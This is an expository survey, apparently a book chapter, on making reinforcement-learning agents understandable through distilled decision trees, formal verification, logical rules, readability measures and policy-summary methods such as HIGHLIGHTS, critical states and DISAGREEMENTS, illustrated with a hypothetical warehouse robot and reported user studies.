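Choosing the same action as the network in most states doesn't guarantee that a surrogate will earn a similar reward either. In *ReShap*, a method for distilling networks that play video games, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted several surrogates to a LunarLander network. A tree chose the same action as the network in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of its reward. Another surrogate, a formula that turns weighted sums into a probability for each action, agreed in 73% of states and earned 198.4% of the network's reward. They had collected states only from the network's own runs, so the tree may have reached situations it had no examples of.

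A tree can match its agent's recorded actions exactly. One of their agents for the game Ms. Pac-Man took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, and its tree has a single leaf, "always action 8". The tree is easy to read, and it shows users how bad the agent is.

### What a proof needs

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because they are easier to verify than networks. One of their tests used a simplified Pong with a single paddle and walls on the other sides. VIPER's tree for it had 31 nodes and played perfectly in test games. To prove that it would never miss, they needed three things besides the tree:

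- equations for how the ball and paddle move
- a set of starting states, here with the ball in the upper half of the screen and moving at a minimum vertical speed
- a definition of failure, here the ball reaching the bottom where there is no paddle

A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints, then looked for a starting state that leads to failure.

The solver found a fault in the tree. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs, adding a question at the top of the tree or lengthening the paddle. With either one, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The network didn't have this fault, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether it had others. An inspector who judged the network by studying the tree would have rejected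 the network for a fault it didn't have, and after the repair would have approved it because of a proof that applies only to the tree.

The proof also depends on how accurately the equations describe the environment. Bastani and colleagues had no such equations for the original Pong, so they could calculate only how far a state could change before the tree's action changed. Their safety proof for cart-pole uses simplified physics and covers the first ten time steps.

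An engineer can prove from the policy alone that the warehouse robot never moves near a person unless its battery is at the lowest level, by checking all 1,800 relevant rows. To prove that the robot never gets stranded, the engineer also needs to know how fast the battery drains and how long people stand in the way. Neither proof would help if the sensor failed to detect someone.

Engineers can verify networks too. For the original Pong, checking a tree took less than three seconds per state, while checking a network took between 12 and 649 seconds each for four states and was unfinished after an hour for a fifth state. Kohler and colleagues object that such comparisons partly reflect differences in software, since trees and networks need different tools. When they used the same tool on networks of different sizes, the smaller ones were much faster to verify. Someone who only needs a proof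 may therefore do better with a small network than with a tree that imitates a large network.

### Cutting a tree down

A tree with 1,024 leaves is too big to read, even if it is faithful. Ringer and Tokic shortened theirs by removing branches, running the policy again and undoing any cut that cost too much reward. The method that worked best in most of their environments starts with the branches that the agent uses least. In one step it reduced a cart-pole tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance. The results for a version of LunarLander with continuous engine power were less tidy. The original network earned 262 there, and these are some of the trees along the way:

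| Leaves | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 |
| 126 | 163.5 |
| 116 | 137.9 |
| 32 | 206.4 |
| 31 | 168.2 |

The tree with 32 leaves kept 78% of the network's reward, which is impressive for a tree that fits on one page. Luck probably played a part, because it also beat trees almost four times its size, removing one more leaf cost 38 points, and rewards varied a lot from run to run (plus or minus 91 for the 32-leaf tree). Anyone who picks the best small tree from a long series should test it again on new runs.

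Removing the least-used branches is risky when the tree is meant as an explanation. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, so they check the reward after every cut. But suppose the warehouse robot meets a person while its battery is nearly flat only once in ten thousand trips. Cutting the branch for that case would hardly change the average reward, so the cut might pass the check. The shorter tree would deliver parcels about as well, but it would be wrong about what the robot does in that case, which is what the worker needs to know.

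### Rules that match less than they seem to

Logical rules often seem the most readable form. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) extracted them from two agents that fetch shelves in a simulated warehouse. The researchers first defined the terms the rules could use, such as whether the agent is carrying a shelf and how far away the nearest requested one is. A program then searched for the shortest set of rules that would account for recorded actions. It found ten rules for one agent. Under one rule, an empty-handed agent moves forward if a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. Under another, an agent carrying a requested shelf turns right if a delivery point lies to the east.

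The rules are human-readable and apparently meaningful, as Veronese and colleagues say. They also measured how often the rules implied the action the agent took. This figure rose from about 8% early in training to a peak of almost 30%. It was highest for loading a shelf and much lower for moving and turning, perhaps because an agent can reach the same place in many ways. It generally fell when they tried the rules in larger warehouses. The measure is also lenient, since it doesn't penalise a rule for recommending actions the agent didn't take.

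Someone given the ten rules without that figure would probably mistake them for the agent's policy, because they cover every type of action, sound sensible, and give no sign that they miss most of what the agent does.

### Measuring readability

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network, although trees are commonly believed to be readable by nature. Lipton suggests that, on a strict definition, a model is transparent if a person can take the inputs and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. He adds that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the work needed for one decision. VIPER's Pong tree has 384 questions and 385 leaves, but no path has more than 16 questions. An auditor could trace a single move in a minute or two, but a user who wanted to know how the agent plays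 would have to read the whole tree and remember most of it.

Kohler and colleagues turned this distinction into two measurements that don't require human volunteers. They used the time a computer needs to calculate one action to approximate the effort of tracing a decision, and the size of the program in bytes to approximate the effort of reading the whole policy. They first wrote out roughly 40,000 policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks, as plain code with each calculation visible. This was necessary because a single line that calls a library can hide any amount of computation.

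Trees were more readable than networks when readability was measured by running time, but networks could be more readable than trees with a similar number of parameters when it was measured by size, as Lipton had suggested. No form was best everywhere, since a small network gave the best balance of readability and reward on LunarLander and a tree did on Pong. The number of variables in the state mattered a great deal. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 variables, but none solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180.

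These measurements are easy to make and useful for comparing many candidates. Kohler and colleagues judged them by whether they matched the findings of earlier user studies, and did not run a new one. A byte count also doesn't measure whether the variables mean anything to the reader. Their version of Pong used the positions of objects instead of pixels, so readers can understand a question about the ball's height.

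### Whether people can follow a readable policy

Small trees do well when people do the calculations themselves. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), participants recruited online worked through models by hand and found trees easier than neural networks. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that participants using a tree or a list of rules as a decision aid were faster than those using a simplified network, and rated their aid easier to use. When participants later saw the full network, they said they would have given up on it.

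Qian and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a distilled policy. They showed 50 people situations from Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree, and asked them four times which action the tree would lead to. They conclude that their method preserves human comprehension, but the test gives little support for this. The correct answer was the tree's action, not the network's, so the test couldn't show whether anyone understood the original agent. They also didn't compare the tree with any other form of explanation. The published tree is only three questions deep, but the performance they report is for the full tree.

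The variables are a bigger problem. A network had compressed the screen into 16 unnamed numbers, so the first question in the tree is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. A person can answer that correctly without knowing whether it concerns a ghost or a wall. Lipton makes the general point that each part of a model can make sense only if its inputs do. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their features lack clear meanings, and plan to supply them using models that connect images with language.

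Following a model correctly is also different from using it well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a formula that added up amounts for features such as floor area. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight features but gave the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

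People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. People who saw all eight features and their weights were the worst, even compared with those who saw no formula. Those who saw the two-feature formula didn't follow the model's advice more closely than people given the hidden eight-feature version, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

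The researchers also included some apartments that the model priced badly. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who could see the formula corrected this error less than those who couldn't. The same happened in a repeat with 750 people and lower prices. The difference disappeared in a third experiment, in which people made their own estimates before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, except among participants warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

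The formula did help the researchers find faults. They designed the traps by reading it and noticing how much each bathroom added to the price. But they had time and were looking for weaknesses, as an engineer or auditor would be, while the participants were working through one apartment after another. The participants were also members of the public using a price formula rather than operators supervising an agent, so the results may not carry over exactly. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that an operator who can see the robot's full tree will notice when the robot is about to do something foolish. A warning that the current situation is unusual may help more.

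### When to hand over the whole policy

Anyone explaining a policy should first check whether the readable version is the policy that runs. If a tree performs almost as well as the network, the simplest solution is often to run the tree. Users can then read the real policy, and engineers can prove properties of it. If the network has to be kept, the tree counts as a complete description only if someone has shown that the two agree in every state. For the warehouse robot, that means comparing 4,000 pairs of actions, which takes a computer a moment. For an agent that works from camera images, checking every state is usually infeasible.

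Users also have to be able to observe, or at least understand, the things the policy refers to, and to find their answer in the time they have. An auditor with an afternoon to examine one recorded decision can use a tree with hundreds of leaves, but the worker in the aisle can use perhaps three or four questions, and only if they can observe the answers, for example by checking the robot's battery light. The description should be tested on a few users, because a low leaf count doesn't guarantee that they can follow it.

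If the policy fails either test, a partial summary is usually better than a short tree. A tree gives an answer for every state, including those where it is wrong, and all its answers look equally certain. Suppose pruning has removed the question about the lowest battery level. A worker who reads the remaining tree learns that the robot waits for people, but not that there may be an exception. A summary that reads "It waits for people when its battery light is green; we haven't checked what it does when the light is red" covers fewer states, but a worker who reads it will stay out of the way when the light is red.

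## Choosing which situations to show

The choice of situations for a partial summary matters a great deal when the summary consists of video clips, because viewers base their whole impression of the agent on a minute or two of footage. Researchers have therefore looked for rules that pick the most informative moments from long simulated runs. Saulières counted 29 works on policy summaries, most of which present short sequences of an agent's states and actions.

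### Clips of the moments that matter most

HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, selects moments when the choice of action makes a big difference to future reward. It scores the importance of a state *s* as the gap between the best and worst Q-values there:

*I*(*s*) = maxₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*) − minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*)

A turn in a city scores low if taking the next turn instead would lead to a similar arrival time. Deciding whether to leave a motorway scores high because missing the exit causes a long delay. If the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this score is the same as the weight VIPER gives a state when it samples examples for a decision tree.

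The designer also sets a budget of *k* clips, each *l* states long. Amir and Amir used five clips of 40 states. The algorithm works like this:

1. Run the agent in a simulator and calculate the importance of each state it reaches.
2. If the summary has fewer than *k* clips, save a clip around that state.
3. If the summary is full, find the clip with the lowest importance. If the new state scores higher, replace that clip with a new one.
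4. After saving a clip, ignore the next 50 states, so that clips don't overlap.
5. Stop after a fixed number of runs (50 in the experiments).

Each clip contains the important state, the 29 states before it and the 10 after it, because viewers would learn little from a single frame.

Suppose the summary holds clips that score 12, 20, 31, 45 and 49, and the agent reaches a state that scores 25. HIGHLIGHTS replaces the clip that scores 12 with a clip of the new state. The final summary may not contain the five highest-scoring states, because the algorithm can save a state that scores 25 and then skip one that scores 60 shortly afterwards.

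If the most important moments resemble one another, the clips will too. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (for "diversity") therefore compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary and keeps the one with the higher score. If the new state scores 25 and is most similar to the one that scores 45, the algorithm discards it. If it is most similar to the one that scores 20, it replaces that clip, and the clip that scores 12 stays. The designer has to supply a measure of similarity between states, such as the distance between their lists of features.

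### Two experiments with Pac-Man

Amir and Amir tested whether these clips help people tell better agents from worse ones. They trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826, respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned them 10 cents.

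The first experiment, with 40 people, compared HIGHLIGHTS with clips from the start of play and with random clips. The odds of choosing the better agent were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. For example, if 60% of people chose correctly with random clips, the second ratio would mean that about 78% did so with HIGHLIGHTS. The advantage over random clips was significant only for the choice between the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. The opening clips were particularly misleading for the 200-game and 2,000-game agents, which should have been the easiest pair to tell apart. Amir and Amir suspect that the best agent took more risks early in the game, which viewers mistook for bad play.

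The second experiment, with 48 people, compared random clips with both versions of the algorithm. The odds of a correct choice were 3.06 times as high with basic HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.15 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than basic HIGHLIGHTS only for the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game agents (odds ratio 4.2). Participants often explained that choice by mentioning a clip in which the ghosts caught the weaker agent.

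People's confidence didn't reflect their accuracy. When participants in the first experiment compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents, HIGHLIGHTS made them more accurate than random clips did but no more confident. For one of the other pairs, random clips made them more confident without making them significantly more accurate. In the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS again improved accuracy over random clips but not confidence. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it left out.

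HIGHLIGHTS-DIV has since become a standard benchmark, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) used it as the video-based comparison for written summaries. But the Pac-Man experiments tested a fairly narrow skill, choosing the better of two players. A viewer can do that without being able to predict what either player would do in a particular situation, and the worker in the aisle needs to make such predictions.

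### A danger the agent hasn't learned about

HIGHLIGHTS would work well for the original warehouse robot. The exception missing from the colleague's sentence has an importance of 56, the same as its VIPER weight, so the summary would probably include it.

Now suppose the company buys a second robot of the same design. During its training, nobody ever happened to be near when its battery was at the lowest level. Its Q-values for that combination are therefore guesses based on other situations, and they leave out the cost of hitting someone:

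| Situation | Lowest Q-value | Highest Q-value | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Person near, battery charged | −40 | 9 | 49 |
| Person near, battery at its lowest | 4 | 6 | 2 |

In the last situation, the robot drives on, which is the action worth 6. Basic HIGHLIGHTS leaves this situation out. Once the simulated runs include five separate encounters with people while the battery is charged, five clips of the robot stopping for a person fill the summary, and a state that scores 2 can't replace any of them.

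HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also leaves out the dangerous case if similarity depends mainly on where the robot is and whether a person is near. The closest match in the summary is then a clip of the robot stopping for someone, and the dangerous case's importance of 2 is less than that clip's 49. If the similarity measure gave battery level heavy weight, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV might include the dangerous case, because the closest match could be a clip of the robot crossing an open floor on a low battery, which has an importance of only 0.5. But a designer would have to know already that the battery mattered, which the summary was supposed to reveal.

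More simulations wouldn't fix this, because the importance score comes from the agent's own estimates. A state gets a low score if the choice of action makes little difference, but also if the agent has failed to learn that it makes a big one. Amir and Amir acknowledge that low-quality agents might not recognise the states people would consider important. One remedy they suggest is to combine scores from several agents. For the two warehouse robots, taking the higher score would put the dangerous case first, but averaging 56 and 2 gives 29, which is still below 49. If every robot had gone through the same training, none would give the dangerous case a high score.

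They also criticize the formula because the worst available action may be one no agent would ever consider. With many possible actions, almost every state has a terrible option and therefore looks important. Later studies often use the gap between the best and second-best actions instead, but this measure gives a score of zero to a state with two equally good actions and three disastrous ones.

### Critical states

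*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) proposes showing users the states in which the agent strongly prefers certain actions. If an obviously dangerous situation is missing from these states, users can infer that the agent doesn't treat it as dangerous and be ready to take over.

They define a critical state in two ways. Under one definition, a state is critical if its best Q-value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a threshold. If waiting is worth 9 to the second robot and its four possible moves are each worth −40, the difference is 39.2. In the dangerous state, where all the values lie between 4 and 6, the difference is at most 1.6.

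The other definition needs only the policy's action probabilities. A state is critical if their entropy, −Σ π(*a* | *s*) log π(*a* | *s*), is below a threshold. Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action in that state and highest if every action is equally likely. This definition works only for agents whose training rewarded them for acting randomly wherever the choice made little difference. The warehouse robot always takes the same action in a given state, so its entropy is zero everywhere and all 4,000 states would count as critical. Even for agents trained this way, Huang and colleagues found the Q-value definition more reliable.

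To avoid showing near-duplicates, the researchers recorded 10,000 time steps, took the most critical 10%, sorted these into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each. Sixty people then judged two policies for driving on a simulated motorway. One had less training and failed in a few simple traffic situations, although the two crashed about equally often. Each participant saw critical states, a minute of continuous driving or randomly chosen states, then rated how likely they would be to take control in new situations. Only those who had seen critical states were significantly more willing to take over from the worse policy than from the better one. They were also less willing than the other groups to take over from either policy, which is not entirely desirable when a policy fails in some of those situations.

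It is much less certain that users can notice what is missing. In an earlier study with 72 people, Huang and colleagues assembled sets of critical states for the game Pong by hand, some with a deliberate error. Participants trusted the policy much less if they saw it take a wrong action. If an important state was missing, their ratings hardly fell, and there was only weak evidence that they took control more often. Anyone can work out which moments matter in Pong, but a supervisor looking at ten pictures of the warehouse robot would have to think of the flat battery unprompted, then decide whether the robot ignores that situation or the summary ran out of space.

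### Common situations and full coverage

The simplest alternative is to sample moments at random from the agent's runs, so that situations appear about as often as the agent meets them. This suits someone who wants to know what the agent usually does, such as the planner estimating deliveries, but it often misses rare events. *GUITAR* (2026) examines agents that operate apps through their screens. In a booking app, the most visited quarter of states made up 78% of the data and the least visited quarter made up 2.7%. Five moments drawn at random from such data would miss the least visited quarter about 87% of the time.

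A designer can also choose to include rare states. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) built summaries from several properties of an agent's experience, including how often it visited a state and how certain it was about what to do. According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of explanation methods, confident choices can indicate an agent's capabilities and indecisive ones its limitations. Sequeira and Gervasio trained agents with different goals and ways of perceiving a video game, then asked people to judge each agent's strengths and weaknesses from clips of its play. People who saw only good moments or only bad ones could form the wrong expectations. Those who saw a mix of frequently and infrequently visited states got a correct impression of the agent's general ability.

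Someone who knows which features could be hazardous can divide the states into groups by those features and show at least one clip from each group. For the warehouse robot, splitting states by whether a person is near and whether the battery is at its lowest level gives four groups. An engineer can start the simulator in each group, so the dangerous case appears even if it never came up in normal running, and whatever Q-values the robot gives it. This soon becomes impractical as features are added, since ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 groups. It also finds only hazards that somebody has thought of. Lage and colleagues instead choose examples using a model of how viewers generalise from what they see.

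### Where two agents disagree

A buyer choosing between two good robots may find that their HIGHLIGHTS summaries look almost the same, because good agents often treat the same moments as important and handle them equally well. An experiment in *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) gives some support for this. A strong and a weak policy for cart-pole, a pole-balancing problem, chose the same action in 80% of the states that mattered most, and differed mostly in less important states.

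*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) introduces an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS, which shows where two agents would act differently. One agent, the leader, controls a simulation, and in every state the algorithm checks what the second agent would do. If the second agent would act differently, the algorithm lets it take over for a few steps, records where it ends up, then returns to the point of disagreement and continues with the leader. The agents then swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.

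There are usually far too many disagreements to show, so the algorithm ranks them by how far apart the outcomes are:

importance = | *V*(*s*ᴸ) − *V*(*s*ᴰ) |

Here *s*ᴸ and *s*ᴰ are the states that the leader and the other agent reach after the same number of steps. *V* adds both agents' valuations of a state, after rescaling each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1. Comparing outcomes rather than actions filters out differences that soon disappear, such as whether an agent overtakes a car on the left or the right.

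In the first of two studies, 74 people chose the better of two agents in Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The pairs were drawn from three agents, whose average scores were 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. For all three pairs, people who saw disagreements chose correctly significantly more often than people who saw a HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent. Many of those who saw HIGHLIGHTS thought the best player was indecisive, which Amitai and Amir trace to a single clip of the frog hopping back and forth between logs.

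The second study's results were less clear. Forty-five people watched both kinds of summary for simulated cars and judged which of two cars showed more of a certain trait, such as keeping its distance. They judged significantly better with the DISAGREEMENTS clips for one pair of cars but not for the other. The advantage arose mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips happened to show a car in the same lane every time. Neither study found a significant difference in confidence or satisfaction. DISAGREEMENTS also shows both agents on one screen, so some of its advantage may come from the layout rather than the choice of states.

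This method suits the buyer, but it can't reveal a fault that both agents share, such as both warehouse robots driving on when the battery is at its lowest. It also assumes a short list of possible actions. Two cars that can steer at any angle will almost never choose the same angle, so nearly every state would count as a disagreement. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) therefore proposes a measure of how far the agents' behaviour diverges.

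### Replacing decisions with a default

Pouget and colleagues measure a state's importance by overriding the agent. They begin with a simple default, such as repeating the previous action, and a definition of success, such as earning more than a certain reward. Then they run the agent many times, each time replacing its action with the default in a random selection of states. A state ranks high if runs tend to succeed when the agent makes its own choice there and fail when the default replaces it. The scoring formulas come from software testing, where engineers use them to find the lines of code most likely to cause a bug.

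This doesn't rely on the agent's estimates, because the score depends on how the runs turn out. It also covers unfamiliar situations, since the replaced actions take the agent to places it wouldn't normally go. For the second warehouse robot, an engineer could count any collision as a failure and use waiting as the default. Runs in which the robot waited at the lowest battery level would hit fewer people than runs in which it made its own choice. The most helpful decisions are ranked first, so this dangerous one would end up near the bottom, and someone looking for faults should read both ends of the list. The choice of default matters too. If the default were to repeat the previous action, a robot that was already moving would keep moving, and the replacement would change nothing.

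To test the rankings, Pouget and colleagues kept the agent's own actions only in the highest-ranked states, used the default everywhere else, and measured how many states they needed to recover 90% of the original reward. They needed 31% of the states for cart-pole and 21% for the video game Pong, compared with 65% and 79% when they ranked the states at random. But a small share of the states can make up most of a game. In Space Invaders, 30% of the states were enough, but the agent spent 93% of its steps in them. In six of the 23 Atari games tested, the simplified policy never reached 90%, because they had grouped similar screens too crudely or the runs had missed too many states.

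No participants watched clips or read a ranked list in these experiments, and Pouget and colleagues say that any strong claim about interpretability would require a user study. The ranking also depends on correlations between decisions and results. *Causal policy ranking* (2021), a follow-up, replaces these with a causal measure.

### Agents without Q-values

Many agents provide no Q-values. Some were never trained to estimate them, and a company that sells an agent may not give users access to them. HIGHLIGHTS doesn't work at all for these agents, and other rules lose only part of what they do:

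| Rule | Suits | Needs Q-values? | Shows the second robot's dangerous case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS, either version | Judging how skilled an agent is | Yes | No, unless the similarity measure happens to help |
| Critical states | Deciding when to take over | Not for the entropy version, which needs action probabilities | No |
| Random sampling | Seeing ordinary behaviour | No | Only if it is common |
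| Coverage of chosen features | Checking suspected hazards | No | Yes, if the features include people and the lowest battery level |
| Disagreements | Choosing between two agents | To rank disagreements, but not to find them | Only if the other robot acts differently |
| Replacement with a default | Finding decisions that change the result | No | Near the bottom of the ranking, if the default is to wait |

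Agents built on large language models usually work through a task in a long series of steps, and they have no table or network from which to read a Q-value. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates the value of each point in a run by restarting the agent from there many times and counting how often it succeeds. Suppose 8 out of 10 restarts succeed from just before a step, but only 3 out of 10 from just after it. The step has lowered the chance of success by about 0.5, and is probably worth showing to an engineer. The method requires many extra runs and an environment that can be restored exactly to an earlier point. This is feasible for a coding task but not for a delivery to a real customer.

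Summaries made of clips also depend on visual input. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* describes them as unsuitable for agents with other kinds of input, such as personal assistants.

### Adding reasons to the clips

A well-chosen clip shows what the agent did but not why. Researchers have tried to show the reasons as well, by marking what the agent was looking at and by showing which rewards it expected.

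Saliency maps take the first approach, highlighting the parts of the picture that most influenced the agent's choice. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards, one of which included an extra penalty for being eaten by ghosts. They split 133 people into four groups, which saw random or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without saliency maps. Participants named the objects that mattered most to each agent, described its strategy and chose the better of two agents.

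Choosing better clips helped more than adding saliency maps. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were significantly better at naming the objects and more satisfied with the explanation. Those who saw them without saliency maps also chose the better agent more often than those who saw plain random clips. The maps made no significant difference to any task, though there were signs that they improved people's written descriptions when the clips were well chosen. Most participants didn't mention the maps when explaining their answers. Highlighted areas that move during a video are hard to follow, and viewers also have to work out what they imply. One participant didn't know whether to prefer an agent that looked around the board or one that concentrated on a small area.

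Saliency maps may be more useful for finding out what an agent relies on. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), 31 students watched two agents play Breakout almost identically, although one of them relied on extra "hint" pixels. Without saliency maps, 68% thought this agent was mainly following the ball, but with the maps, 68% correctly identified the hint pixels.

Reward decomposition shows what the agent expects to gain or lose. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward, and adds them up to choose an action. Here is how the two warehouse robots' values might break down with a person near and the battery at its lowest:

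| Robot and action | Deliveries | Moving near people | Flat battery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, move north | 5 | −9 | 0 | −4 |
| Original, wait | 2 | 0 | −62 | −60 |
| Second, move north | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Second, wait | 5 | 0 | −1 | 4 |

Both robots move, but only the original predicts a penalty for moving near someone. An engineer who saw the zero for moving north in the second robot's row would notice the gap in its training. But the engineer would see that zero only if a method other than the robot's own importance score had selected this state.

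Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested showing such values as bar charts. Participants, 127 for a driving simulation and 159 for Pac-Man, had to work out which rewards each agent weighted most heavily. Some saw situations selected by HIGHLIGHTS and others saw randomly sampled ones, either as videos or as still pictures with bar charts. The charts significantly improved accuracy in both environments. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and only without the charts.

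Combining HIGHLIGHTS with charts was no better overall than showing charts for random situations, but it may have helped when two rewards were similar in size. One simulated driver received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants identified its preference 55% of the time with both HIGHLIGHTS and charts, 44% with charts for random situations, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS videos and 18% with random videos. The groups were small enough that the gap between 55% and 44% could be due to chance. Although people who saw the charts did better than people who saw videos, they weren't more confident or satisfied.

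Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favored the charts. They asked people which rewards an agent preferred, and the charts display almost exactly that. The result doesn't show that the charts would help a worker predict whether a robot will stop. Their agents learned the separate values during training, so a buyer can't get those values from a finished network that outputs only the totals.

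## Choosing examples from which people can infer the rest

Rules that select clips by importance don't account for what viewers will conclude from them. Two people can watch the same five clips and expect different behaviour from the agent because they reason differently. Some researchers therefore treat a summary as a lesson. They start with a user model, an assumption about how a person generalises from examples, and look for the examples that would best help such a learner work out the rest of the policy. The general name for this approach is machine teaching.

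### Teaching passengers how a car drives

In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) looked for a quick way to teach passengers a self-driving car's style. On an empty motorway, an aggressive car and a cautious one both stay in lane at the speed limit, so a passenger could watch for an hour without learning how they differ. If a car speeds up to cut in front of another, the passenger can see at once how it weighs safety against progress.

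Their program chose examples from 21,216 simulated traffic situations. To choose them, it needed a model of the user, and the standard model was a perfect reasoner. This learner considers every way the car might weigh factors such as distance from other cars, acceleration and turning, and rejects any weighting under which the observed drive isn't exactly the best one. One example was enough to teach this learner, because every wrong weighting would have produced a slightly different drive.

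People can't see differences that small. Huang and colleagues therefore also tried five models of less exact learners, and recruited 191 people online to compare the examples chosen for each model. After watching the examples, participants saw four possible drives in each of six new situations, picked the one that matched the car's style and rated their confidence. The best examples were those chosen for a learner that keeps any weighting whose best drive would look physically close to the observed one. People who saw these did significantly better than people who saw the single "sufficient" example. Showing more examples didn't help in itself, and most of the other four models were little better than the perfect reasoner. The best model's advantage is probably overstated, because it was identified from the same results.

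The chosen examples also weren't significantly better than eight randomly selected drives. The researchers found a likely reason in the participants' mistakes. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to assume that it always merged in front. They did worse on the missing case than people who had seen no merging at all. Five clips of the warehouse robot stopping would mislead a viewer in the same way. When the program added examples until every type of manoeuvre appeared, people did significantly better than with random drives, but only just (*p* = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Random examples that covered every manoeuvre weren't significantly better than ordinary random ones, so the user model seems to have helped too.

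### The objective

Lage and colleagues state the general problem as a formula:

max over *T* of ρ(π̂(*T*, *M*), π), subject to |*T*| = *k*

Here *T* is a set of *k* examples, each a state with the action the agent takes there, and *M* is the user model. The learner described by *M* would reconstruct the policy π̂(*T*, *M*) from the examples, and ρ measures how similar that policy is to the agent's policy π. The task is to find the *k* examples from which this learner would reconstruct the agent's policy most accurately.

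The designer has to choose ρ and should base the choice on the user's needs. A ρ that weights all states equally can hide the errors that matter to the worker in the aisle, as an overall fidelity figure does. For that worker, ρ should count only states with a person nearby and give extra weight to the dangerous ones. For the planner, ρ could compare the number of parcels delivered.

Trying every set of examples is impossible even for small problems. There are about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to choose ten of the warehouse robot's 4,000 states. Algorithms usually add one example at a time, choosing whichever helps the assumed learner most, so the resulting set may not be the best possible.

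### A learner who works out the agent's goals

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards behind an agent's behaviour. As a user model, it describes someone who infers the agent's goals from its actions, then predicts its next action by planning as if they had the same goals. Lage and colleagues cite evidence from cognitive science that people sometimes understand one another this way.

The usual version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as steps taken or muddy cells crossed. The learner knows the features but not their weights, *w*. If the agent takes route A when it could have taken route B, then A must be at least as good as B under the true weights:

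*w* · (μ(A) − μ(B)) ≥ 0

The term μ(A) lists how much of each feature the agent accumulates on route A, usually with later amounts discounted. Each comparison of two routes divides the space of possible weights along a straight boundary and rules out everything on one side.

A delivery robot crossing muddy ground makes this concrete. The example is adapted from Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the robot moves in four directions on a grid, each step costs 1, and crossing a muddy cell costs an extra amount *m* that the learner doesn't know. Fixing the cost of a step at 1 loses nothing, because doubling both costs would leave every choice the same. The learner sees three deliveries:

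| Example | Route taken | Route refused | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 steps, no mud | 6 steps, one muddy cell | 8 ≤ 6 + *m*, so *m* is at least 2 |
| 2 | 6 steps, one muddy cell | 10 steps, no mud | 6 + *m* ≤ 10, so *m* is at most 4 |
| 3 | 6 steps, one muddy cell | 12 steps, no mud | 6 + *m* ≤ 12, so *m* is at most 6 |

The first two examples place *m* between 2 and 4. The third doesn't narrow this range, because a robot that won't walk four extra steps to avoid mud won't walk six.

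The learner still doesn't know whether *m* is 2.5 or 3.5, but this makes no difference if each layout has only one muddy cell. Two routes between the same cells on such a grid always differ by an even number of steps, so with either value the robot will accept a detour of two steps and refuse one of four. If two muddy cells could lie on the short route, the examples would no longer be enough. If the detour were six steps, a robot with *m* = 2.5 would cross both cells, because the total penalty is 5, but one with *m* = 3.5 would take the detour, because the total penalty is 7.

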